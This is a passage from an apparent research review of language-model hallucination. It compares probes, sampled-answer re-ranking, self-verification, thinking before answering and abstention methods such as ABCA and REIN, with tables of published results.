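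For very rare facts, a system that searched the web still wrote more accurate biographies than Chain-of-Verification. The argument for matching remedies to hallucination type predicts this, because the model probably never learned many of those facts.

### Choosing among sampled answers

Another approach is to have the model answer the same question many times and pick the best answer. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) did this with TriviaQA, sampling 30 answers to each question at a temperature of 1. They trained a probe to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's activations at the words of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about Connecticut's capital. They selected the answer the probe scored highest.

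They also sorted the questions by what appeared among the 30 answers. The table compares the probe's choice with the model's ordinary answer, made by taking the most probable word at each step.

| What appears in the 30 answers | Mistral-7B-Instruct: ordinary → probe | Llama-3-8B-Instruct: ordinary → probe |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly the right answer | 88 → 89% | 93 → 92% |
| A right and a wrong answer about equally often | 32 → 78% | 43 → 60% |
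| Mostly one wrong answer, with the right one at least once | 11 → 53% | 12 → 43% |
| More than ten different answers, including the right one | 23 → 56% | 28 → 52% |
| Mostly refusals | 6 → 28% | 6 → 27% |
| Mostly one wrong answer, never the right one | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% |
| More than ten different answers, never the right one | 1 → 0% | 0 → 0% |
| All questions | 63 → 71% | 69 → 73% |

The gains are largest when the model sometimes produces the right answer but doesn't favour it. When asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon" once. The probe chose the correct answer, Blaenavon.

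The six-answer test would probably have classed that error as ignorance. If a model gives the right answer once in 30 attempts, six attempts will all be wrong about 82 percent of the time. Re-ranking can therefore correct some errors that look like ignorance in a smaller sample.

A correct choice doesn't prove that the model knew the answer, though. A probe that recognised only that "Caerleon" was wrong would also have chosen Blaenavon, because there was no other candidate. The same could happen whenever there are only two answers. Recognising one wrong answer is a weaker explanation for the gain on questions with more than ten different answers, where rejecting one still leaves many to choose from.

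The results for individual classes also make re-ranking look more powerful than it is, because the researchers defined the classes using the same samples they re-ranked. Picking the most common answer, for example, must fail whenever one wrong answer dominates. Over all questions, this majority vote scored 67 percent for Mistral and 71 percent for Llama, so the probe added only 4 and 2 points. For the base versions of the two models, the probe did no better than the majority vote, and for base Mistral it did 3 points worse. Orgad and colleagues present the probe as a way to study models, not as a remedy. They also found that a probe trained on one kind of task often works poorly on another.

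### Right answers that a model never writes

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues tested more directly whether a model favours the right answer internally. They define knowledge by ranking. For each question, they pair every right answer a (there may be several wordings) with every plausible wrong answer b. If S is some way of scoring answers, the model's knowledge according to S is

K = (number of pairs with S(a) > S(b)) / (number of pairs)

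A K of 1 means that every right answer outranks every wrong one. Some scores use only the model's word probabilities, such as the probability of writing the answer or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its activations, such as a probe's, gives a clearly higher average K than any score based on its word probabilities.

For example, Gemma 2 9B was asked which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

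| Candidate answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Gemma would usually answer "BMW", but the probe ranks both right answers first. Across three models and four types of fact, the probe had an average K 40 percent higher than the best score based on word probabilities. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma but 14 percent for Llama, mainly because asking Llama whether an answer was correct already worked fairly well. The researchers trained the probe mostly on questions the model could answer, so that the probe would learn to tell right answers from wrong ones and not just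 familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones.

For 9 percent of questions, the probe favoured a true answer that the model never wrote in 1,000 attempts. The figure is 7.2 percent counting only cases where the model also gave that answer a probability below 1 percent.

The researchers then used the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers. This raised average accuracy across the three models from 21.2 to 23.7 percent.

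| Per 100 questions | |
|---|---|
| The probe chooses a right answer | 24 |
| The model writes a right answer, but the probe prefers a wrong one | 21 |
| The probe would choose the right answer if someone supplied it | 8 |
| The probe would not choose the right answer even then | 47 |

A better probe could recover some of the 21, although Gekhman and colleagues suspect that many of those right answers were guesses. No method that only re-ranks the model's answers can recover the 8. Recovering those requires another source of candidates, such as a document or a second model, which would bring in outside information. The experiment may also slightly overstate the probe's accuracy, because every answer the researchers added was correct. Adding plausible wrong answers that the model never writes would show whether the probe just gives unusual candidates higher scores.

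### When the checker lacks the fact

Suppose a model never learned the land surveyor's birthplace but drafts an answer naming a town. If it then answers the question again to check the draft, it may repeat the same town and approve the error, or name a different town and reject the draft even if the first guess happened to be right. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) raises the same concern about Chain-of-Verification, especially for specialised subjects such as engineering.

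*Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that checking a fact takes the same knowledge as producing it, so a model should gain little from checking its own answers. In the experiment, Qwen2 models wrote 128 answers to each of 3,610 questions from the Natural Questions dataset and rated each answer's correctness. Keeping only the higher-rated answers improved accuracy by less than one percentage point for every model, although the largest model got 41 percent right before filtering. On small sudoku puzzles, where a model can check a solution against the rules, filtering raised the largest model's accuracy from 9 to about 26 percent.

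Recognising a fact seems to require less training than recalling it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, for example that a medicine called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The models learned to judge whether a proposed answer was right before they could produce the answer themselves. After further training on unrelated facts, the models lost the ability to recall the invented facts sooner than the ability to recognise them.

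Models may therefore be able to check a fact they have learned only weakly. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right half the time. When researchers proposed scores instead, it accepted 80 percent of the correct ones and rejected 88 percent of the false ones. But the researchers always included a correct score, whereas the models in *Mind the Gap* had to find a correct answer among their own. This may explain much of the difference between the two results.

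Models with too little training on a fact could neither recall nor recognise it. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in its family, produced almost no correct stock prices, basketball scores or lottery numbers. When asked to check answers, it rejected about half of the correct ones and approved 71 percent of the false ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted one set of lottery numbers from 2002 without checking them, on the grounds that statements in such prompts are often accurate.

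A model can also know a fact and still be poor at checking answers about it. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models began giving the new answer but continued to accept the old one. Their training data included no statement that the old answer had become false.

### Self-correction without outside information

A simpler form of checking is to show a model its answer and ask it to try again. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tried this with five models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* One task was to find true/false values that satisfy a logical formula. Another was to answer the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. These percentages come from their counts of changed answers.

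| | Logic: errors corrected | Logic: right answers lost | Exam: errors corrected | Exam: right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | under 1% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | under 1% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro (3 for logic, 2.5 for the exam) | 100% | 0% | 16% | 27% |

In the logic task, the formula contains everything needed to check an answer, so a model can insert its values and see whether they work. The exam questions often depend on knowledge they don't contain. Accuracy on the exam still rose for all five models, by 1 to 7 points, but only because they had so many errors to correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on its second attempt 12 percent of the time after a wrong answer and 23 percent of the time after a right one, so the second attempt looks more like another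 guess than a correction. Some of the corrections are probably luck, because the exam lists the possible answers.

More capable models don't necessarily correct a larger share of their errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that the most accurate of three models on a set of maths problems corrected only 17 percent of its own errors, while the other two corrected a share 1.6 to 1.7 times as large. Its explanation is that a strong model's remaining errors are harder ones. But that model made only 30 errors, so the 17 percent is about five corrections.

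### Using the check to abstain

The best reply to these objections is that a checker doesn't need the right answer to be useful. If a model names a different town each time someone asks about the surveyor, the disagreement is a good reason to answer "I don't know". Self-verification would then help with both kinds of error, by selecting a better answer when the model has learned the fact and declining to answer when it hasn't.

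Choosing among sampled answers can't help when the model gives more than ten different ones and none is right. But these cases are also among the easiest to recognise. A probe that Orgad and colleagues trained to identify questions that draw many different answers had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which the model mostly repeats one wrong answer.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied repeated errors. They called an error self-consistent if the model's ordinary answer and 15 sampled answers were all wrong in the same way. The scores below are AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA.

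| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among sampled answers (semantic entropy) | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.95 | 0.85 |

Checking for disagreement works very well when errors vary between answers, but is close to chance when the model repeats the same error. Some self-consistent errors must come from ignorance too, since a model can learn a common misconception without ever learning the truth. The reply therefore holds only for ignorance that shows up as uncertainty.

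How a system asks for the check also matters. In tests by Davidson and colleagues, several models often declined to produce lottery numbers, but no model declined to judge whether a proposed answer was right. A system that asks only "Is this correct?" may therefore get a confident verdict from a model that would have refused the original question. Rewording the original question and asking it again avoids this. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) uses such rewordings when preparing training data for self-verification, to see whether a model's answers stay consistent.

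The second model in the last row of the table helps because different models tend to repeat different errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6 percent of the time. But a second model adds outside knowledge, so this method no longer checks the first model only against itself. Such help may become more important as models grow. Among the Qwen and Llama models that Tan and colleagues compared, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones.

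## Thinking before answering a factual question

Thinking uses extra computation to produce intermediate text before the model drafts an answer, whereas self-verification uses it afterwards. The benefit of thinking is easy to see for a maths problem, where each step gives the model something to build on, but less obvious for a question with no steps to work through, such as where Oasis played their first gig.

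If the argument for matching is right, thinking should recover many of the facts that a model has encoded and few of those it hasn't.

### Encoded facts that models can't recall

Calderon and colleagues tested this with WikiProfile, their benchmark of 2,150 Wikipedia facts. Each fact has ten questions: two for the original-context test of encoding, four for recall, and four multiple-choice versions of the recall questions. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form the Scottish band Love and Money. The original passage names the band first, so a "direct" question asks for the bassist and a "reverse" question asks for the band.

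The researchers tested 13 Google and OpenAI models with and without thinking and graded more than four million answers. Some models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3, were not specially trained to think, so the researchers prompted them to reason step by step. A fact counts as recalled only if the model passes all four recall questions. The last two columns below are calculated from the published shares.

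| | Encoded | Recalled without thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Recovered by thinking: encoded facts | Recovered by thinking: other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 72% | 15% | 58% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 62% | 22% | 64% | 17% |
| GPT-5-mini | 83% | 44% | 20% | 52% | 19% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96% | 66% | 10% | 34% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76% | 36% | 9% | 21% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14% | 1% | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |

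Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, among the strongest models at the time, encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them without thinking. Larger models differed from smaller ones mostly in having encoded more facts. The share of facts that Gemma 3 had neither encoded nor worked out fell from 85 percent in the 1B version to 23 percent in the 27B version, while recall failures became more common.

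In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the encoded facts that the model couldn't recall directly, but only 5 to 20 percent of the facts it hadn't encoded. (A figure caption in the paper gives the second range as 5 to 15 percent, but GPT-5-mini's results fit only the wider one.) The argument for matching predicts this difference. The result is also better evidence than the steering experiments, because the encoding test is quite different from the questions that thinking has to answer.

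The comparison still favours encoded facts a little. A model that already answers both direct questions about a fact needs help only with the reverse ones, and in the larger models 40 to 50 percent of failures were on reverse questions alone. A model that has never learned a fact will usually fail all four questions, so thinking has to correct more answers. The samples of unencoded facts are also small for the best models. Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode only about 40 facts, and thinking recovered about 6 of them. GPT-5-mini is a better test because it failed to encode 363, of which thinking recovered about 68.

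### Rare facts and reverse questions

Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5 percent of the popular facts and 94.5 percent of the rare ones. Without thinking, it recalled 85 percent of the encoded popular facts but only 63 percent of the encoded rare ones. Thinking added 11 points for popular facts and 20 for rare ones.

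Reverse questions showed a similar pattern. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 83 percent of its encoded facts when asked directly and 74 percent when asked in reverse. Thinking reduced this gap from 9 points to 2. Thinking did not narrow these gaps for the Gemma 3 models.

In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had stored the association in both directions but couldn't produce the answer. But a model could also answer correctly by working forwards from each option. If asked which of four bands had Bobby Paterson as its bassist, it could recall each band's bassist and choose the match.

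Rewording the questions made no significant difference to overall success, which is surprising because Kim, Gal and their co-authors could fix many errors by paraphrasing. The results may be compatible, because a new wording could help a model recall some facts but prevent it from recalling about as many others.

### Two doubts about the encoding test

The original passage may help a model guess. Calderon and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro to reject facts that were too easy to infer, such as the country of an airline based in Johannesburg. Gemma 3 1B passed the encoding test for only 14 percent of the facts, so the passages don't give most answers away. But a larger model could make much better guesses from the same passages, and the facts it can guess may also be ones it can work out by thinking. Guessing could therefore account for part of the difference between encoded facts and the rest.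 Running the test on passages about events after a model's training ended would show how often the model guesses correctly.

Wikipedia facts are also unusually well covered in training data. Developers probably prioritize Wikipedia, and these facts came from the opening paragraphs of its pages. The encoding rate of 95 to 98 percent is therefore weak evidence about local history or company records, where many more errors may come from facts the model never learned. The difference in what thinking recovers is more likely to hold for such subjects, but nobody seems to have tested it on them.

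### Why thinking helps with a one-step question

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues studied three models whose thinking they could switch on and off. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and 1,000 simple questions from EntityQuestions. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both datasets, often by more when k was large. On SimpleQA-Verified, it nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's score at some values of k.

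Thinking didn't help more on questions that needed several steps than on simple ones, although the test included few complex questions. Breaking a problem into parts is therefore unlikely to be the main reason thinking helps.

One possible reason thinking helps is the extra computation. A model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so it does more when it writes more text before answering. To test this, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6 percent without thinking to 26.2 percent on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on EntityQuestions. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the gain didn't come just from switching the model into thinking mode. In one case, the model wrongly said the National Inventors Hall of Fame admitted Mary Engle Pennington in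 2019, but with enough filler it gave the right year, 2018.

More filler stopped helping after a while. On SimpleQA-Verified, results improved up to about 2,000 tokens and then got worse.

The other reason is what Gekhman and colleagues call factual priming, in which recalling related facts makes the answer easier to produce. With thinking switched off, the model was asked for the tenth king of Nepal and named Jitari Malla. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then took the list from its reasoning, removed the statement that gave the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with thinking off. The model again answered correctly, but when filler of the same length replaced the list, it named the seventh king.

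On both datasets, lists of recalled facts helped more than filler of the same length. On EntityQuestions, the list alone worked as well as the model's full reasoning. But the researchers removed only statements that linked the answer to the question, so some lists may still have mentioned the answer in another context, and that mention alone could make the model more likely to choose it.

It is hard to say how much each mechanism contributes. With ordinary thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 27.9 percent of SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9 percent of EntityQuestions. If those figures are comparable with the filler results, filler alone accounts for more than three quarters of the gain when the model answers once. The facts seem to matter more over many attempts, where filler fell well short of real thinking.

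A model that samples more varied answers is more likely to be right at least once in 100 attempts, even if it recalls nothing better. Calderon and colleagues checked for this by measuring how consistently models were right. In models trained to think, thinking increased the share of questions for which nearly all eight answers were correct, which variety alone can't explain. In most of the Gemma 3 models, step-by-step prompting increased the share of questions with at least one correct answer but reduced the share with nearly all answers correct. Asking an ordinary model to think may therefore mostly give it more guesses.

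### Invented facts in the reasoning

A model that primes itself with related facts can make some of them up. Gekhman and colleagues sampled Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning 100 times per question and used a model with web search to check every fact in it.

| Final answers that were right | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All the checked facts were true | 41.4% | 71.1% |
| At least one was false | 26.4% | 32.2% |

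Much of this gap arises because a model is more likely both to invent facts and to answer wrongly when a subject is obscure. The researchers therefore compared samples of reasoning about the same question, plotting the share of right answers after reasoning with a false fact against the share after reasoning with only true ones. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where a line with a slope of 1 through the origin would mean no difference. If the fitted lines also pass near the origin, false facts are associated with about 15 percent fewer right answers, compared with 36 and 55 percent fewer in the table. The false facts may not cause all of even this smaller loss, since a model that misidentifies the person in the question will probably get both the intermediate facts and the answer wrong.

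Choosing better reasoning raises accuracy slightly. The researchers estimated that using only reasoning that contained some explicit facts would raise accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9 to 30.2 percent, and that also requiring all of those facts to be true would raise it to 31.3 percent. On EntityQuestions, accuracy would rise from 56.9 to 58.4 percent with the first requirement and to 59.8 percent with both. The checker searched the web to verify the facts, but a system with web search could simply look up the answer. Selecting reasoning this way is therefore more useful for training models, for example by rewarding true intermediate statements.

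### Correct answers lost by thinking

The recovery rates for WikiProfile leave out facts that a model recalls directly but gets wrong after thinking. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports both gains and losses from thinking on TriviaQA. With thinking, Qwen3-8B corrected its answers to 11.7 percent of all questions and changed correct answers to wrong ones on 7.5 percent. The table below converts the paper's results for five models into the share of originally wrong answers that were corrected and the share of originally correct answers that became wrong.

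| | Right without thinking | Errors corrected | Correct answers lost | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 25% | 16% | 22% | +7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40% | 20% | 15% | +6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52% | 25% | 14% | +4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 59% | 26% | 11% | +4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 61% | 26% | 10% | +4 |

In one example, a model answering without thinking correctly said that Australia administers Christmas Island. With thinking, it confused the island with British territories and answered "the United Kingdom". So thinking can cause a model to get a fact wrong despite knowing it, as well as repair such errors. When thinking turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the reasoning often contained phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure". Some of the changes in both directions are probably due to chance, because the model sampled its answers and might have changed some of them on a second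 run without thinking.

Wang and colleagues developed a training method, MARGO, to reduce these losses. It uses reinforcement learning with GRPO but changes the groups of answers. Ordinary training compares answers with thinking only with each other, whereas MARGO puts six of them in a group with two direct answers. Apart from a scaling factor, the expected advantage of an answer with thinking is then

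(r − μ_T) + (1 − α)(μ_T − μ_N)

where r is the answer's reward, μ_T and μ_N are the average rewards with and without thinking, and α is the share of the group that uses thinking (here 0.75). Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, half of the answers with thinking are right, and the direct answers are all right. Then μ_T is 0 and μ_N is 1. A right answer with thinking gets 0.75 instead of 1, and a wrong one gets −1.25 instead of −1. The model learns to avoid reasoning that does worse than answering directly.

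MARGO raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy with thinking on six sets of factual questions from 27.6 to 29.6 percent, while ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data raised it to 27.9 percent. The training questions had to be ones where thinking made a clear difference. A smaller version of the model hardly improved when trained on randomly chosen questions.

### Training models to recall

Developers train models to think mostly about mathematics and code, which may not teach them to recall facts well. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA with a reward that depended only on the final answer and its format.

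| GPT-OSS-20B, right answers | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without thinking | 45.2% | 24.6% | – |
| With thinking | 60.1% | 30.7% | 3.5% |
| With thinking, after training | 70.0% | 34.9% | 4.1% |

The gain on SimpleQA was not statistically significant. After training, the model's reasoning was only slightly longer and looked no better to the researchers. Often the model just named the right answer sooner.

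Thinking may not be needed for the improvement. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 7 or 8 billion weights to answer directly, again rewarding only right answers. They removed any test question about a fact that appeared in the training questions, so the models couldn't learn the test answers during training. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 30.2 to 46.4 percent on Natural Questions and from 63.5 to 69.9 percent on TriviaQA. On average, accuracy rose by about 27 percent of its starting level. Step-by-step prompting and taking the most common of 32 answers both helped much less.

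Whether training fixed an error depended on how close the model already was to the right answer. Before training, the researchers sampled 128 answers to each question.

| Right answers among 128 samples before training | Errors corrected by training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6–13% |
| 9–16 | about 52% |
| 65 or more | about 84% |

Given 256 attempts, the untrained models found most of the answers that the trained ones gave on the first attempt. Yang and colleagues conclude that training makes existing knowledge easier to produce and doesn't add new facts. The 6 to 13 percent in the first row may include facts that the model had encoded too weakly to produce in 128 attempts, like some of the answers that only a probe could detect in earlier experiments. Lucky guesses could also account for part of that percentage.

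The most useful training examples were also questions that the model had failed 128 times. They made up about 18 percent of the training data, but training on them alone gave about 83 percent of the full gain. During training the model occasionally produced a right answer, and the reward made that answer more likely. A developer who labels such questions "unknown" and trains the model to decline them would lose this benefit.

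Neither method clearly improved results on SimpleQA, and Llama's accuracy there fell from 5.4 to 4.7 percent after Yang and colleagues' training. When a model almost never produces a right answer, there is almost nothing to reward. Both groups also gave no credit for declining to answer. In the TruthRL experiments, giving no such credit eliminated abstention and increased wrong answers. Some of the gains may therefore come from guessing on questions the models used to decline.

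### Thinking about facts the model lacks

A fact that isn't in the weights stays missing however long the model thinks. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, prove a version of this for facts that follow no pattern. Suppose a question has m equally likely answers, and I is the amount of information that the model holds about which one is right. Whatever the model does without outside help, its chance of failing to give the right answer is at least

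1 − (I + log 2) / log m

If the surveyor could have come from any of 1,000 towns and the model knows nothing about him, I is 0 and the bound on the error rate is about 90 percent. The bound is loose, since the true error rate is 99.9 percent. Knowing where his father's mill stood would increase I and give the model something to reason from.

The bound doesn't determine whether the model will guess or decline. Zhao and colleagues tested this by varying how much 14 models thought before answering, and told most of the models to answer only when sure. On SimpleQA, more thinking raised the share of questions answered wrongly by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for GPT-OSS-20B, with little consistent gain in accuracy. For GPT-OSS-20B, 95 percent of the new wrong answers were to questions it had declined when it thought less.

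In one case, GPT-OSS-20B was asked when a scientist received an honour. It declined to answer after a little thinking, but with more thinking it went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", which was wrong. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, because the model invented details that supported its first guess. On average, the final wrong answer first appeared 46 percent of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17 percent of the way through at high effort.

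*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) also found that models were more confident in wrong answers when they thought more. On questions that models got wrong at every level of thinking, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew between low and high effort, by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude.

Some models decline to answer more often when they think. Grok-3 mini gave fewer wrong answers to SimpleQA at higher effort, but 93 percent of the wrong answers that disappeared were replaced by refusals, not correct answers. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) reports a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 4, which declined about 15 percent of questions with thinking and 7.7 percent without. Its reasoning on those questions usually began by noting that it might need to search for information. Whether thinking leads to guesses or refusals therefore seems to depend on how the developer trained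 the model.

Most of these experiments don't show which facts the models lacked. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests cases where a model has no knowledge to recall, and reports that reasoning models hallucinated more than other models. Longer thinking can't be the whole reason, because GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at medium effort than at low. The models also differed in other parts of their training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

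*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) comes closer to testing each hallucination type separately. Models chose between two candidates and answered separate questions to show whether they knew the two facts needed to choose.

| Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrong choices | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Knows both facts | 19.0% | 2.6% |
| Knows one | 39.9% | 27.7% |
| Knows neither | 36.0% (9 of 25) | 56.3% (9 of 16) |

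More thinking removed most of the errors when the model knew both facts, and fewer when it knew only one. The last row suggests that more thinking did harm, but it has far too few questions to show this, and random guessing would be wrong half the time. The questions also required a comparison, so thinking may have helped with comparing as well as with recall.

Thinking is much more useful when the model can look things up. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini hard research questions with and without a search tool. With search, more thinking raised accuracy from 41 to 53 percent and cut wrong answers from 17 to 8 percent. Without search, nearly 20 times as much thinking left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

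## Systems that choose a remedy for each question

Thinking can repair one kind of error and make another worse, so a system that could tell the two kinds apart could choose a remedy for each question. It would have to distinguish them without knowing the right answer, which rules out most of the tests described so far. For example, the paraphrase test used by Kim and colleagues needs an answer key to check whether any paraphrase led to a correct answer.

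### Asking from several angles

*Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Aspect-Based Causal Abstention (ABCA), which has a model consider a question from several angles, or aspects, before it commits to an answer. In one example, GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all named Quasimodo, a character in a novel, as the bell ringer of Notre Dame, but gave other answers when the prompt pointed them to written records. ABCA has five steps and uses only prompts and sampled answers.

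1. Two copies of the model agree on up to five aspects, one proposing them and the other rejecting unsuitable ones. For the most popular sport in Japan in 2001, they chose participation and viewer engagement.
2. They give each aspect a weight w, here 0.6 and 0.4.
3. For each aspect, the model writes two lines of reasoning and samples four answers. The probabilities of these answers give the aspect a trust score τ.
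4. A small language model turns the main answer for each aspect into a vector. ABCA finds the weighted centre of these vectors, using the weights α = wτ, and the angle θ between each answer and the centre.
5. If the weighted average angle, Σαθ / Σα, is above 0.5 (about 29 degrees), ABCA abstains because the answers conflict. If the centre lies close to phrases such as "I don't know", it abstains because the model knows too little. Otherwise, it combines the answers.

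The "causal" part is simpler than it looks. The formula for the trust score is

τ = Σ p(c) μ(c) + (1/N) Σ (a − μ(c)) / p(c)

where a is the score of one of the N answers, c is the line of reasoning behind it, p(c) is the share of answers that used that reasoning, and μ(c) is their average score. Within each line of reasoning, the differences a − μ(c) add up to zero. The second sum therefore vanishes, and τ is just the average score of the sampled answers.

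Nguyen and colleagues tested ABCA on four sets of questions, each with some that a model should decline.

| GPT-4.1, without ABCA → with ABCA | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 88.0 → 90.9% | 47.6 → 96.4% |
| KUQ (general questions) | 71.8 → 74.8% | 81.2 → 84.6% |
| AVeriTeC (claims to check) | 68.4 → 72.3% | 27.6 → 38.5% |
| AbstainQA (academic questions) | 85.8 → 87.0% | 42.0 → 52.2% |

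Both columns improve on every set, which is unusual for an abstention method. The largest gain, on TruthfulQA, comes from only 84 unanswerable questions.

The choice of aspects seems to matter less than asking in different ways. Replacing the chosen aspects with three fixed languages (English, French and German) lowered overall accuracy by 2.8 points on TruthfulQA, 2.2 on AVeriTeC, 1.1 on KUQ and 0.3 on AbstainQA. Pooling the reasoning from all aspects lowered accuracy by about 8 points on both TruthfulQA and AbstainQA.

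ABCA's two reasons for abstaining don't correspond to the two kinds of error. If a model never learned the land surveyor's birthplace, it might name a different town for each aspect, and ABCA would report a conflict. If it answered "polar bear" for one aspect and "Arctic fox" for another, ABCA might also report a conflict, although the model holds the right answer. The test questions don't separate these cases either, because their labels don't depend on what a particular model has learned.

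GPT-4.1 with ABCA wrongly declined 232 questions across TruthfulQA, AVeriTeC and AbstainQA. In 169 of these, the right answer had appeared in its reasoning for at least one aspect. Some of those right answers must have been luck, since a claim to check has only a few possible verdicts. The opposite error was common on AbstainQA, where the model answered 209 questions it should have declined. In 170 of them, its reasoning led to a wrong answer without any visible conflict or doubt.

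ABCA can also confuse its two categories, conflicting evidence and insufficient knowledge. Among the AVeriTeC claims it rightly declined, it labelled 14.3 percent of those with conflicting evidence as insufficient knowledge, and 18.7 percent of those with too little evidence as conflict.

The thresholds largely determine the balance between answering and declining. In a test on 200 questions, half of them unanswerable, the strictest setting declined 88 percent of the unanswerable questions but answered only 40 percent of the answerable ones correctly. The figures were 28 and 57 percent for the loosest setting, and 44 and 52 percent for the default. The paper also reports an overall accuracy of 71.5 percent for the default, which can't be right, because an average of the two rates must lie between them. Each question took about 25 calls to the model.

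### Reflecting or declining

*REIN* builds the choice into training, so the model needs only one response per question. It separates reasoning errors, where the model has the knowledge but makes a faulty step, from errors caused by missing knowledge. The model writes its reasoning and a draft answer, then a reflection on whether the draft is right, then a final answer, which may be "I don't know".

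The training uses GRPO with 16 responses to each question. A right final answer earns the largest reward, and two smaller rewards teach the model to choose a remedy:

- The reflection earns 1 if its verdict on the draft is correct and −1 if it isn't.
- If at least one of the 16 final answers is right, each right answer earns 1 and each "I don't know" earns −1. If none is right, "I don't know" earns 1.

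The second rule resembles KARL's. Sixteen failures are only moderate evidence that a model can't answer, because at 95 percent confidence its success rate could still be as high as 17 percent.

The researchers trained the models on GSM8K, a dataset of school maths problems. The table shows what each reward contributed for Qwen2.5-7B on new problems from the same dataset. The wrong-answer figures are calculated from the published accuracy and refusal rates.

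| Training | Right | Declined | Wrong | Wrong drafts the reflection approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers and format | 84.6% | 0.2% | 15.2% | 28% |
| With the reflection reward | 85.2% | 0.0% | 14.8% | 19% |
| With the abstention reward | 84.3% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 20% |
| With both | 85.0% | 6.2% | 8.8% | 11% |

The reflection reward made the model much less likely to approve a wrong draft, but it barely changed the number of right answers. Wrong answers fell almost entirely because the model declined to answer more often. Training the model to reflect two or three times made it overcautious, and its right answers fell to 80.4 and 77.9 percent, respectively.

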